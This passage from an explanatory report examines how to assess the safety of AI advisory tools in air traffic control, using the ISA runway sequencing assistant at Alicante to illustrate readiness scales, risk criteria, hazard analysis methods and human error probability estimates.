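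| Heuristic evaluation | Compares the design with human factors guidelines | HRL 1–6 | Requirements met and not met |
| Agent-based modelling and simulation | Simulates people and systems as interacting agents | TRL 2–9, HRL 2–8 | Event probabilities |
| Bias, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis | Examines how assumptions affect a numerical result | TRL and HRL 2–9 | Ranges around an estimate |
| Task analysis | Breaks the work into steps | HRL 3–6 | Steps where errors could occur |
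| Failure modes and effects analysis | Lists how each part could fail and what would follow | TRL 3–6 | Failures and their effects |
| Hazard and operability study | Brainstorms deviations from normal work, using guide words | TRL and HRL 3–9 | Hazards and countermeasures |
| Human-in-the-loop simulation | Has real operators use the system in a simulator | HRL 5–9 | Observed errors and response times |

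An analyst can therefore calculate a probability with an agent-based model at level 2, whereas human-in-the-loop simulation becomes applicable only at level 5. At level 2, the model's human error rates have to come from other systems or expert judgement, so the result is only as reliable as those inputs. An uncertainty analysis, also listed as applicable from level 2, can show how much uncertainty in those rates affects the result.

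Measurements of people come late partly because they take more effort. For ISA, safety scanning took two people one day, while the human-in-the-loop simulation took eight people about 90 days.

The list contains no dedicated human reliability method. An assessor who needs a human error probability for an event tree must add such a method to the framework's toolbox, which is open to extension.

### Six prototypes at different stages

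The HAIKU project, which produced ISA, had six use cases in all. Stroeve and colleagues give the use cases' maturity and their levels on EASA's scale of AI authority.

| Use case | TRL | AI level |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator for drones and air taxis over cities | 2 | 3A |
| Assistant for rerouting a flight to another airport | 4 | 2A/2B |
| Support for a single pilot after a startling event | 5 | 1B |
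| Runway sequencing assistant (ISA) | 5–6 | 2A |
| Dashboard for analysing incidents at London Luton Airport | 7 | 1A |
| Chatbot to help passengers avoid airborne disease in airports | 6 | 1A |

Apart from ISA, the two use cases with the highest TRLs are at the lowest AI level, and neither directs an aircraft. The city traffic coordinator, which had the most AI authority, was the least mature. It contained no AI, and a person played the part of the machine in a "Wizard of Oz" set-up. Researchers can use such a trial to study how people might work with a coordinator, but they cannot measure P(W), because the software that would make the errors does not exist. In this project, the use case that most needed a risk estimate had the least data for one, though six cases from one project cannot establish a general rule.

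Stroeve and colleagues report that AI is not yet used operationally in cockpits or air traffic control rooms, except for tasks that are not safety-critical, such as improving weather prediction. They place its development there at TRLs 1 to 6 and conclude that their findings must remain qualitative for now. They give an HRL only for ISA, which completed level 5 on both scales. ISA was also tested in a high-fidelity simulation of the kind level 6 requires, but the trials led to so many design changes that Stroeve and colleagues do not consider level 6 achieved.

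### Readiness scales for AI

A conventional TRL can overstate how ready an AI system is. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a model can reach TRL 7 with a successful demonstration in its operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Writing about military systems, they propose five additional gates:

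- alignment, meaning that the system's behaviour matches its commanders' intentions and limits
- justified confidence, meaning that test results support relying on it
- governance, which covers oversight, version control and monitoring
- data readiness, meaning that the training and test data suit the task
- human readiness, meaning that the users have the training and procedures they need

One of their examples is a vision system that works in laboratory lighting but not at dusk. Suppose that its error rate is one in 1,000 by day and one in 20 at dusk, and that 5% of its work takes place at dusk. Its overall error rate is then

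0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345

This is more than three times the rate a daytime test would suggest. A check on data readiness would reveal the missing dusk images, and tests under varied conditions would provide the second error rate. Of the five gates, justified confidence is the closest to a risk estimate because it requires failure frequencies and false alarm rates. But Browne and Bailey do not set a general pass mark. They leave decision-makers to judge whether an error rate of, for example, 5% is tolerable for a given mission.

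They also use "human readiness level" (HRL) differently from the standard, to rate the people and procedures. A supplier could truthfully claim a high HRL in one sense and have a low one in the other.

*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) keeps the standard's nine levels and gives each a technical and a social exit criterion. Its example is a machine-learning model that ranks maintenance jobs using records of past failures. To leave level 2, the team must have cleaned and labelled the records (technical) and chosen guidelines for presenting the results to staff (social). To leave level 4, the team must have trained and tuned the model (technical), and maintenance staff must have tried a prototype on part of their work (social).

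This arrangement makes it harder to measure P(W) while neglecting P(M | W), because the model cannot advance on accuracy alone. But the social criteria include trust and ease of interpretation, and a team could satisfy them without counting how often staff accept a wrong ranking. An assessor would want that count added from level 5 onward. Yalim and Handley also recognise that fixed levels are a problem for models that keep learning after deployment.

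Other scales combine several dimensions by taking the lowest. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, define a nine-level scale in which

final level = min(E, C₁, …, C₆)

E is the level that the test environment supports, and each C is a cap that applies when there is a known gap in, for example, data quality or the legal right to use the data. A model in a field trial might have an E of 7, but a serious flaw in its data could cap its level at 4. Taking the minimum of E and the caps is sensible for safety, because good performance in one area does not make up for a serious gap in another. However, a cap applies only if the project's description discloses a gap, so missing information does not affect the level. A safety assessor would usually want missing evidence to keep the level down.

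The choice of scale can also change the result considerably. Vasquez and colleagues had a language model rate ten graduate theses in robotics and computer vision. The average was 4.7 on the original TRL scale and 6.2 on a version adapted for AI. One thesis received a 7 on the adapted scale largely because its algorithm had reconstructed a single physical object with a real camera. The sample was small and no human experts rated the theses, so the experiment can't show which scale was right, but it does show that an assessor can learn little from a readiness level without knowing which scale was used.

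All these scales rate a system or its users. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) proposes rating the institution as well, for a particular AI system and scope of use, because a TRL does not cover conditions such as human oversight.

### Same level, different risk

The main objection to using readiness levels in risk assessment is that they record completed steps. Malas, Nolte and Jackson (2011) made this point in *Limitations of Readiness Levels*, a presentation for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They explain that a level shows what developers have done and under what conditions. It can indicate programme risk, but it does not measure that risk and is not a predictive tool. Nor does it show how hard the next level will be to reach. In practice, assessors also tend to overestimate maturity.

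The levels are also ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. A system at level 6 is not twice as ready as one at level 3, and neither scale justifies cutting an error probability by a set factor for each level gained.

Two systems at the same level can therefore carry very different risks. Suppose two sequencing tools are both at level 6 on both scales. The first gives a wrong sequence once in 1,000 arrivals, and controllers miss one in ten of these errors. The second errs once in 100 arrivals, and controllers miss three in ten. The team's failure rate per arrival is 0.0001 with the first tool and 0.003 with the second, which is 30 times as high. The consequences of an error can differ even more, since a wrong answer from the passenger chatbot, also at TRL 6, would not put two aircraft on one runway.

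This objection rules out using a level as a risk estimate, but an assessor can still use it to identify premature estimates. If a supplier offers a human error probability of 0.003 at HRL 4, the figure may come from students using a static display, since reaching that level does not require tests with representative users. The assessor can use the figure as a target or as one end of a wide range, but not as a measured rate for working controllers. The same applies to a collision frequency at TRL 2, however detailed the simulation behind it.

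A high readiness level does not guarantee good data. TRL 9 and HRL 9 both require successful operation, but only HRL 9 requires systematic monitoring of how people perform. A tool at TRL 9 and HRL 8 may have been in service for years without anyone counting the errors its users missed.

An update can also make the evidence for a readiness level out of date. Austrian and colleagues compared 100 of the standard's evaluation questions with FAA acquisition documents and found a match for 91. Of the other nine, six concerned habitability and survivability, which they considered irrelevant to air traffic systems. Two concerned whether anyone evaluates upgrades and operational changes once a system is in service. They suggest that other FAA processes cover these two. For an AI tool, the assessor should confirm this, because a retrained model may make different errors from the version that was assessed.

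## Defining the operation, the safety criterion and the failure scenarios

The probability of missing an error applies only to one version of a tool, used under particular rules by people with particular duties. So before estimating anything, the assessor has to define the operation, decide how much risk would be acceptable, and identify how the operation could fail.

### The assessment cycle

Stroeve and colleagues organise this work, and the estimating that follows it, as a cycle of seven steps:

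1. Set the objectives, the scope and the criteria for acceptable performance.
2. Describe the whole operation, including its people, procedures and equipment.
3. Identify varying conditions, meaning anything that could disturb the operation or change how it runs.
4. Build critical scenarios from these conditions.
5. Assess the scenarios.
6. Compare the combined results with the criteria.
7. If the results are too uncertain for a decision, improve the data or the methods and return to step 5.

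Safety is one of ten performance areas that the cycle can cover. Others include security, liability and efficiency. Assessing several areas together can reveal conflicts between them. For instance, tailoring ISA, the Alicante sequencing assistant, to each controller's style might make it more efficient but less useful as a safety net.

The cycle excludes adaptive AI because a system that updates its own logic during operation has no stable configuration to assess. It also excludes generative AI, which Stroeve and colleagues did not study. They expect that assessing it will require additional methods.

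A project team can cross this boundary without noticing. Early focus groups with Alicante controllers and supervisors produced a requirement that controllers give ISA feedback for continuous learning. After simulator trials, Stroeve and colleagues concluded that to improve efficiency, ISA would have to learn from each controller's way of working. The cycle would no longer apply to ISA if it did this during live operations, but if the developers collected the feedback and retrained ISA offline, an assessor could treat each release as a new fixed version. A director at the air traffic organisation expected something like offline retraining, with a benchmark that ISA must pass whenever it receives new training data.

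### What the concept of operations has to settle

The concept of operations is the agreed description of which person or system does each task, with what authority and under what conditions. For ISA, it covers a single runway and suggestions for at most the next three aircraft. The controller has the final say and can switch ISA off.

A safety review of ISA found that its developers had not yet analysed declared fuel emergencies or hijackings. The concept of operations could include these events in ISA's scope, or it could require controllers to ignore ISA when they occur. If it required controllers to ignore ISA, the assessor would have to consider whether a busy controller would remember to do so.

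Switching ISA off also affects the risk calculation. Suppose ISA gives a wrong sequence once in 1,000 arrivals while it is on, and controllers use it for 80% of arrivals. The rate of wrong ISA sequences over all arrivals is then 0.0008, but the other 20% of arrivals carry the risk of manual sequencing, which may have grown if the controllers are out of practice.

The description should include any other AI in the tower. SafeOPS Consortium's *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (2022) evaluates a proposed AI tool that would help tower controllers handle go-arounds. A tower with both tools would use AI to choose the sequence and to recover from a bad one. If both relied on the same faulty aircraft data, the two defences could fail together.

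### Absolute and relative criteria

*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024) defines safety as a determination that a system's risks satisfy requirements on the allowable probabilities of harm. Under this definition, assessors cannot call an operation safe until those requirements are set.

An absolute criterion is a fixed limit. For example, US airworthiness rules limit how often aircraft equipment may enter states that could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and they require the equipment to alert the crew (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*). The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 guidance puts the limit for a catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft at about one per billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 guide to plant changes uses a benchmark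 of one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years.

These two limits differ in how they account for people. The nuclear figure covers the plant, so a risk model can include operators' errors directly. The aviation figure applies to failure conditions of aircraft systems, and the analysis includes the crew mainly through assumptions about how they would respond. Neogi and colleagues note that crews do not always respond as designers expect, and that the industry has no well-established guide to checking these assumptions. An assessor therefore can't apply the one-in-a-billion figure as it stands to a controller working with ISA.

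A relative criterion compares the new operation with an existing one. Under European rules for air traffic services, for example, a changed operation should be as safe as before, and a provider that expects it to be less safe has to justify that. Stroeve and colleagues also used relative criteria for ISA, with current operations as the reference.

The choice can decide the outcome. The invented figures below extend the earlier Alicante example.

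| Probability | Without ISA | With ISA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sequence, per arrival | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| No timely go-around after that | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Possible collision, per arrival | 0.00000025 | 0.0000001 |

ISA passes a relative test because it lowers the risk by 60% compared with today's operation. It fails an absolute limit of one possible collision per 100 million arrivals because its rate is ten times that limit. Today's operation exceeds the limit by even more, so a regulator who applied the limit only to new tools would reject ISA and keep the riskier operation.

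A relative comparison can also be more reliable than either estimate in it. If the chance of no timely go-around is really 0.01 in both columns, both collision rates are ten times too low, but the ratio between them is still 0.4. The ratio stays correct only if the error changes both rates by the same factor. For example, clearances with ISA might come later and in more confusion, tripling the last factor with ISA but not without it. The risk with ISA would then be 0.0000003 and would fail the relative test too.

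A relative criterion is defensible when people already accept the existing operation as safe, someone has measured its risk, and the new tool leaves most of the operation unchanged. Alicante partly meets these conditions, since the runway, the radio procedures and the go-around stay the same. But Stroeve and colleagues give no current rate of runway collisions or incursions for the tower, so they had no numerical baseline.

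The criterion also needs a unit of exposure, such as risk per flight or per year. If ISA lets the airport handle 20% more flights at the same risk per flight, the expected number of accidents per year also rises by 20%, and someone has to decide whether that counts as "no worse".

An absolute criterion suits an operation with no real predecessor, such as the city drone coordinator in the same European project, or an existing operation whose risk is already too high. Its weakness is that the assessor must determine the actual level of risk, and it may be impossible to check by observation whether the operation meets a very low limit.

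Regulators can combine a limit on the increase in risk with a limit on the total. Under the nuclear guide, an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million reactor-years counts as very small. Regulators consider increases up to ten times that size only if the plant's total core damage frequency stays below the benchmark of one in 10,000 reactor-years.

British aviation guidance also includes the criterion that a risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (SafeTeam Consortium, 2025) explains that a risk meets this criterion when reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. ISA could pass a numerical test and still fail this one if a cheap audio alert would prevent many missed changes.

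### From varying conditions to a scenario

Varying conditions include everyday differences as well as breakdowns. For ISA, Stroeve and colleagues list differences in reaction time among controllers and pilots, shift handovers, blocked radio channels, landing-time errors in unfamiliar wind, pilots who enter the runway without clearance, and a sudden failure of ISA. Such a list has to be broad because, as Yu and colleagues explain, operations that mix human and automated control have the hazards of both, plus new ones from the interaction. They add that these operations are not necessarily riskier overall, because the person and the automation may compensate for each other's failures.

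To build a scenario, the team picks a critical event, such as two aircraft needing the runway at once, and works out which conditions could contribute to it. The team groups similar conditions to keep the number of combinations manageable.

In the distraction scenario, which combines several of these conditions, ISA moves a waiting departure ahead of an arrival, but a distracted controller misses the change and clears the departure for take-off late, forcing the arriving crew to go around. Stroeve and colleagues also give a version in which ISA's landing time is right, for example because the arriving aircraft really has been delayed, and the controller's late clearance uses up the gap.

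Invented times show how the conditions combine. Suppose ISA predicts a landing in 120 seconds, and a departing aircraft needs 70 seconds from clearance until it has left the runway. The margin is

margin = actual landing time − clearance time − 70

with all times in seconds after the change appears. Suppose also that the arriving crew go around if the margin is below 10 seconds.

| ISA's prediction | Controller | Landing at | Clearance at | Margin | Result |
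|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Prompt | 120 | 10 | 40 | Both aircraft continue |
| Correct | Distracted | 120 | 45 | 5 | Go-around |
| 25 seconds too late | Prompt | 95 | 10 | 15 | Both aircraft continue |
| 25 seconds too late | Distracted | 95 | 45 | −20 | Go-around needed to avoid a conflict on the runway |

The earlier event tree began with a wrong sequence from ISA, so it would leave out the second row, where ISA is right and the crew still have to go around. In the third row, the prediction is wrong but a prompt clearance leaves enough time, so counting every inaccurate prediction as dangerous would overstate the risk. The assessor needs a second starting event for late clearances and a definition of how large an error has to be before a sequence counts as wrong.

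### A day with the controllers

The ISA team used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured brainstorming session, to look for further problems. Six people met for a day in Madrid: a chair and a secretary with human factors experience, ISA's product owner, who was also a tower supervisor, and three tower controllers who had used ISA in an earlier simulation.

They worked from a diagram showing, at each time step, what the aircraft were doing, what ISA had calculated and what the controller probably believed. At each step they applied guide words such as "not done", "other than" and "too late", and asked what could cause each deviation and what might stop it. They covered normal use, a shift handover and a go-around.

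In one step, an arriving aircraft is flying too fast and ISA should propose a new sequence. In the "not done" case, ISA misses the problem. The group did not think this had a safety consequence, because the controller would re-sequence the aircraft anyway, though reliance on ISA might make them a little late. In the "other than" case, ISA reports a problem that doesn't exist. The group considered this more serious, since it could damage trust and produce a dangerous sequence.

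The first judgement is worth re-examining because it assumes that a controller who has come to expect warnings will still notice the fast aircraft without one. The group itself recommended testing this in a simulator by having ISA fail and seeing whether controllers detect it.

By the end, the controllers felt that they could compensate for ISA's failures and keep the operation safe. Their view has some weight because they had used the tool, but they were predicting their own vigilance, which nobody had yet measured. The study looked only at what ISA displays and how controllers react. No data scientists took part, so the study did not examine how faults in the data or model might produce a wrong sequence.

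### Eight sessions in the simulator

In spring 2025, eight tower controllers with 3 to 17 years of experience each used ISA in a full-scale training simulator of the Alicante tower. After training on ISA, each could choose whether to use it during a long scenario, which included a busy period of 40 arrivals and departures an hour. They were interviewed afterwards.

The controllers generally found ISA's explanations clear, but some wanted more time to react. They asked for ISA to make sequence changes more prominent, add sound to critical warnings and recalculate faster. Some also found ISA too cautious to improve efficiency.

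These results support changes to the display, but they do not give a probability of missing a wrong sequence, because detection of ISA's errors was not tested. ISA did not reach level 6 on either readiness scale, so it also could not move on to tests in the operational environment.

Stroeve and colleagues propose three ways to narrow the safety rating, which still spans acceptable and tolerable. Researchers could insert wrong sequences into simulator sessions and record how many the controllers catch. They could test the landing-time model on real traffic, including unusual winds and military aircraft. They could also build an agent-based model of the controller, the pilots and ISA to estimate how often runway incursions would occur at different traffic levels. An incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the runway. Stroeve and colleagues did not build this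 model, so the risk of incursions with ISA remains unquantified.

### A checklist of team failures

The Alicante case suggests six failures to look for in any human-AI team. The examples below are possibilities, not events from the trials.

| Failure | How it could happen at Alicante | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | The controller follows an order that puts the wrong aircraft first | Wrong sequences accepted, out of all wrong sequences |
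| Right advice rejected | The controller clears a departure that ISA has correctly moved back | Correct changes rejected, out of all correct changes |
| Silence taken as safety | ISA misses a fast arrival, and the controller does not check for one | Conflicts missed by both, out of all conflicts that ISA misses |
| Advice too late | ISA recalculates slowly and leaves too little time to respond | Late changes, out of all necessary changes |
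| Unclear authority | The display has adopted an order that the controller has not agreed to | Actions taken on conflicting orders, per 1,000 sequence changes |
| Failed handover | The next controller does not know that ISA is off | Handovers with missing or wrong information about ISA, out of all handovers |

An event can fit more than one row. If a correct warning arrives late and the controller then rejects it, the assessor should count one failure and record both causes. Counting it twice would overstate the total risk.

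Silence is the hardest of these to observe. Neogi and colleagues describe a simulated day of 60 drone delivery flights, in which researchers at Pennsylvania State University gave one vehicle a weakening battery. The researchers tried several ways of having people and software check on each other, and none detected the problem perfectly. Extra monitoring added to the workload. In real operations, a skipped check usually goes unnoticed when nothing is wrong, so incident reports will rarely show how often people skip checks.

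Authority is often unclear because one party is allowed to act while another is responsible for the outcome, which Neogi and colleagues call an authority–responsibility mismatch. ISA can change the displayed order, but the controller remains responsible for the runway. The controller must therefore also check the display, and the concept of operations has to allow time for this.

### Three ways to look for failures

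A HAZOP is one of several methods for finding scenarios. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work out how each component could fail and what would follow. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, map who or what controls what, identify unsafe control actions and work out why those might occur. According to Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), STPA can start at the early concept stage and covers software and human operators.

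Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, lists four types of unsafe control action. The Alicante examples show how an analyst might apply them:

- The controller does not give a necessary command, such as telling an arriving crew to go around.
- The controller gives an unsafe command, such as a take-off clearance with an arrival too close.
- A normally safe command comes too early or too late, as in the distraction scenario.
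- A control action stops too soon or lasts too long. If the analyst treats ISA's alert as a control action, its blinking could stop before the controller has seen it.

The ISA project used a HAZOP but neither FMEA nor STPA, so the entries for those two below are illustrative.

| Method | What it finds in this case | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Missed and false alerts, overload from repeated changes, and practical remedies from controllers | Problems that the group does not think of, and technical causes if no technical expert attends |
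| FMEA | Lost radar data, a failed landing-time model or a frozen display, with the effects of each | A late clearance when every component works as designed |
| STPA | A clearance based on an outdated picture of the runway, and gaps between ISA's authority and the controller's | Which of its many scenarios matter most, unless the analyst adds a ranking |

FMEA and STPA differ most clearly in the version of the distraction scenario in which ISA is right. The prediction is accurate, the display is correct and the controller follows it. No component has failed, so an FMEA has no obvious place to begin. An STPA analyst would begin with the unsafe clearance and ask what the controller believed. One explanation is that the display shows the order but not how much of the gap remains, which suggests adding a countdown.

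Leveson illustrates the same type of accident with an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Its software was designed to block reverse thrust while the aircraft was in the air. Because of hydroplaning and other factors, the software did not detect that the aircraft had landed, so the pilots could not use reverse thrust to slow down.

FMEA is still useful for the technical side, which the HAZOP left out. With it, analysts would ask what ISA displays when radar data stops arriving. A HAZOP also has the advantage of drawing on the knowledge of the people who will do the job, and the one for ISA took only a day.

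The original form of STPA does not deal systematically with several controllers sharing authority. Neogi and colleagues describe an extension, STPA-Teaming, for finding unsafe combinations of actions, such as gaps, overlaps and failed transfers of authority. At Alicante, an analyst could use it to examine a handover during which ISA changes the sequence and each controller assumes that the other has seen the change.

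Some regulators also use bow-tie diagrams, which put an unwanted event in the middle, its causes and preventive barriers on the left, and its consequences and recovery barriers on the right. At a two-day workshop at the UK Civil Aviation Authority in September 2024, 21 members of the SafeTeam project concluded that this method is not appropriate for higher levels of automation, because it handles changing interactions between people and machines poorly. They based this judgement on group exercises and did not test how many hazards people find with each method.

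### The argument over numbers

Many of STPA's proponents regard it as a replacement for probabilistic risk assessment, mainly because they think probabilities for software and human decisions have no sound basis.

Software does not wear out, and it does the same thing each time under the same conditions. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson argues that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. A record of past component failures is little help in predicting such flaws, and neither redundancy nor careful coding removes them. Human decisions depend on what people believe and how the system presents information to them, so an error rate from an older system may not apply to a new one. Leveson adds that people are poor at judging likelihood and tend to dismiss an event as improbable if they can't easily imagine how it would happen.

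Leveson's main example is an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, and it considered only redundant hardware and rigorous software development as protections. An STPA study found realistic ways for this and other supposedly improbable failures to occur, some involving crew behaviour that the official assessment had assumed would not happen.

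The 2024 presentation goes further and states that probabilistic risk assessment requires independent failures and does not work for software or for human errors in complex systems. It also cites two evaluations in which results varied by three to four orders of magnitude. With variation on that scale, one team could estimate the collision risk at Alicante as one in 10 million arrivals and another as one in 10,000.

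Risk analysts answer the point about software by noting that even if the code is deterministic, the situations it meets are not. Stroeve and colleagues note that even an AI system that always gives the same output for the same input behaves randomly in operation, because its sensor data contain errors. ISA's rate of wrong sequences is therefore meaningful for a fixed version and a defined mix of traffic and weather, and researchers can estimate it by sampling. Because the rate depends on this mix, the concept of operations has to come first.

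The method does not require failures to be independent either, because an event tree can use conditional probabilities, as the Alicante one does. Leveson's criticism applies to analysts who multiply separate failure rates without checking whether one failure makes another more likely.

The claim that every accident Leveson has seen followed a risk assessment that ruled it out is weak evidence, even if true, because it counts only operations that had accidents. To judge the assessments, one would also need data on operations without accidents, and would have to compare predicted with observed frequencies across both groups. The evidence for STPA has a similar gap. Leveson reports that hundreds of evaluations favour it because it identifies more critical requirements or design flaws, but finding more of these does not show how many accidents the method prevents.

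Decision-makers also need to set priorities. An airport that can afford either a better alert or more training has to judge which would prevent more harm, and it can't do that from a list of scenarios alone. For STPA, Leveson suggests replacing likelihood in a risk matrix with the strength of the available controls. A guide to STPA from VTT, a Finnish research centre, adds an optional risk priority number to pick out the most critical results. These methods help with ranking, but they can't show whether an operation meets a limit expressed in accidents per flight.

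The critics have a stronger argument about completeness. Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020) reports Leveson's position that hazard analysis can find problems but can't prove that none remain. The same limit applies to a calculated risk, which covers only the scenarios in the model. A very low figure may mean that the operation is safe or that the analysts left out an important scenario. Risk analysts have little direct evidence that quantification makes operations safer.

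Stroeve and colleagues accept that fault trees and FMEA have known limits for software, AI and human behaviour. They suggest adding STPA to their toolbox, but they also want quantitative simulation for more mature systems. For ISA, this would mean using STPA to find scenarios, such as the late clearance after a correct prediction, and then quantifying those for which researchers can measure error rates and response times. A scenario without such data, perhaps a hijacking while ISA is on, would go into the risk report as unquantified, because leaving it out of the total without saying so would treat its probability as zero.

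## Estimating human error when an AI gives advice

Every failure scenario that involves a person needs a human error probability. In the Alicante event tree, the assessor has to replace the invented 0.1 for P(M | W), the chance that the controller misses a wrong sequence from ISA. Human reliability analysis (HRA) can estimate this probability before any trial, using error rates from similar tasks. Those error rates come mostly from people working without AI advice, and specialists disagree about how much that matters.

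### From a task to a number

An analyst first defines a human failure event by stating who fails to do what, and by when. For example, "The controller does not reject a wrong sequence before clearing the departing aircraft for take-off" is specific enough to have a probability, because an observer could watch 100 wrong sequences and count the failures. "The controller misuses ISA" is too vague to have a probability because it doesn't specify what counts as a failure.

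The analyst then picks a base probability for that type of task and multiplies it by a number for each condition that makes failure more or less likely:

HEP = base probability × factor 1 × factor 2 × …

*Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) describes this mix of standard values and context factors as the usual pattern. The main methods differ in their starting points.

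| Method | Starting point | What adjusts it |
|---|---|---|
| THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) | Error rates for small steps, such as reading a gauge | Shaping factors, and dependence between steps |
| HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) | Generic task types | Error-producing conditions |
| CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method) | Control modes, meaning how far people are in control of the situation | Common performance conditions |
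| SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk HRA) | Two task types, diagnosis and action | Eight shaping factors |
| Phoenix | 19 ways in which a crew can fail to gather information, decide or act | A network of causes with a probability at each link |
| IDHEAS-ECA (Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment) | Five cognitive functions | 20 factors, plus a separate calculation for time |

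Alan Swain developed THERP in the 1960s, and analysts still use numbers from its 1983 handbook for nuclear control rooms. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri criticise early methods such as THERP and HEART for treating the operator like a mechanical or electrical component. They find that CREAM and SPAR-H pay more attention to working conditions but, unlike Phoenix, lack a model of how those conditions cause errors.

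Air traffic control has its own method, the Controller Action Reliability Assessment, which Europe's air navigation safety organisation adapted from HEART and introduced in 2007. An assessor at Alicante might well prefer it, but SPAR-H has simpler arithmetic and shows clearly what happens when an analyst has to rate an AI adviser.

### One task, four ratings

SPAR-H uses a base error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis tasks and 0.001 for action tasks. Its 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883, lists the multipliers that adjust these probabilities for eight performance shaping factors. Its developers designed it for nuclear plants, so someone assessing a control tower would have to justify using its values. The example below only illustrates the method.

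In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain that "diagnosis" covers all the thinking in a task, even just deciding to act, while "action" means carrying out the decision. Rejecting a wrong sequence is nearly all diagnosis. The action is speaking the corrected clearance, which under normal conditions would add only about 0.001 to the error probability, so the calculations below leave it out.

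Suppose the controller has 15 seconds to correct the sequence. Whaley and colleagues recommend setting aside time for the action first, with a small margin, and giving the rest to diagnosis. If speaking takes five seconds, ten remain. If the controller needs all ten to notice the change and realise that it is wrong, the time is "barely adequate", which multiplies the error probability by 10. SPAR-H treats failure as certain when there is less time than the task requires. The controller must weigh two aircraft, a shifting wind and a displayed order that does not fit the radar picture, so the analyst rates the task as moderately complex, which multiplies the probability by 2.

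ISA comes in through the factor for ergonomics and the human-machine interface, which also covers software. If the analyst rates its display as good, the multiplier is 0.5:

0.01 × 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1

If the analyst rates the display as poor, the multiplier is 10 and the product is 2, which is impossible for a probability. The manual has a correction for cases with three or more negative factors:

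HEP = (B × F) / (B × (F − 1) + 1)

B is the base probability and F is the product of all the factors. With a poor display, F is 10 × 2 × 10, or 200, and the HEP is 2/2.99, or about 0.67. With a misleading display, the display's multiplier is 50 instead of 10, so F is 1,000 and the HEP is 10/10.99, or about 0.91.

| Rating of the display | Multiplier | HEP in this scenario | HEP if time and complexity were nominal |
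|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Nominal | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Poor | 10 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| Missing or misleading | 50 | 0.91 | 0.5 |

The analyst's opinion of the AI can therefore change the result ninefold for the hurried controller and 100-fold when nothing else is wrong. With the rest of the event tree unchanged, the hurried case leads to a possible collision once in 10 million arrivals if the display is good, and once in about 1.1 million if it is misleading.

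An analyst could defend at least three of these ratings for ISA. Controllers in the simulator trials generally found its explanations clear, which suggests "good". A changed slot number stops blinking after ten seconds and makes no sound, which suggests "poor". But Whaley and colleagues place faulty indications under "misleading", and P(M | W) applies only when the sequence is wrong. "Misleading" is therefore the best-supported rating for this event, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the controller can still see the aircraft on radar and through the window.

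"Good" may be the right rating for the display in a different event, such as failing to act on a correct warning about a fast arrival, so the analyst should rate the display separately for each event.

Analysts can also enter "insufficient information", which has the same multiplier as "nominal". This is reasonable for familiar equipment, since a lack of complaints suggests the display is ordinary. With a new AI tool, the entry may only mean that nobody has tested how people respond to its errors, yet the calculation would still give a definite-looking 0.2.

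The manual does not explain clearly where the multipliers came from, so Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced most of them to THERP, an older method. In control rooms at the time THERP was developed, a misleading display would typically have been a faulty gauge rather than a plausible recommendation with a stated reason.

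### Cognitive failure and lack of time

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed IDHEAS-ECA for a wider range of situations than older methods covered. As the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) explains, the analyst first identifies the critical tasks, meaning those that must all succeed, and then the cognitive functions that each one needs. The overall error probability is

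P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pc is the probability of a cognitive failure when there is enough time. Pt is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available. The analyst counts mistakes caused by time pressure only in Pc, to avoid counting them twice.

AI advice can enter each function in a different way. The examples are possibilities at Alicante.

| Function | What people do | How ISA could contribute to a failure |
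|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice cues and gather information | The controller misses the blinking number, or scans the radar less because ISA usually gives a warning |
| Understanding | Fit the information into a picture of the situation | The controller accepts ISA's reason for the change without considering the wind |
| Decision-making | Weigh options and choose | The controller treats ISA's order as the default and does not compare it with the alternative |
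| Action execution | Carry out the decision | The controller decides correctly but reads the wrong aircraft's call sign from the display |
| Interteam coordination | Work with other teams | The tower and the approach controllers plan for different orders because only the tower can see ISA |

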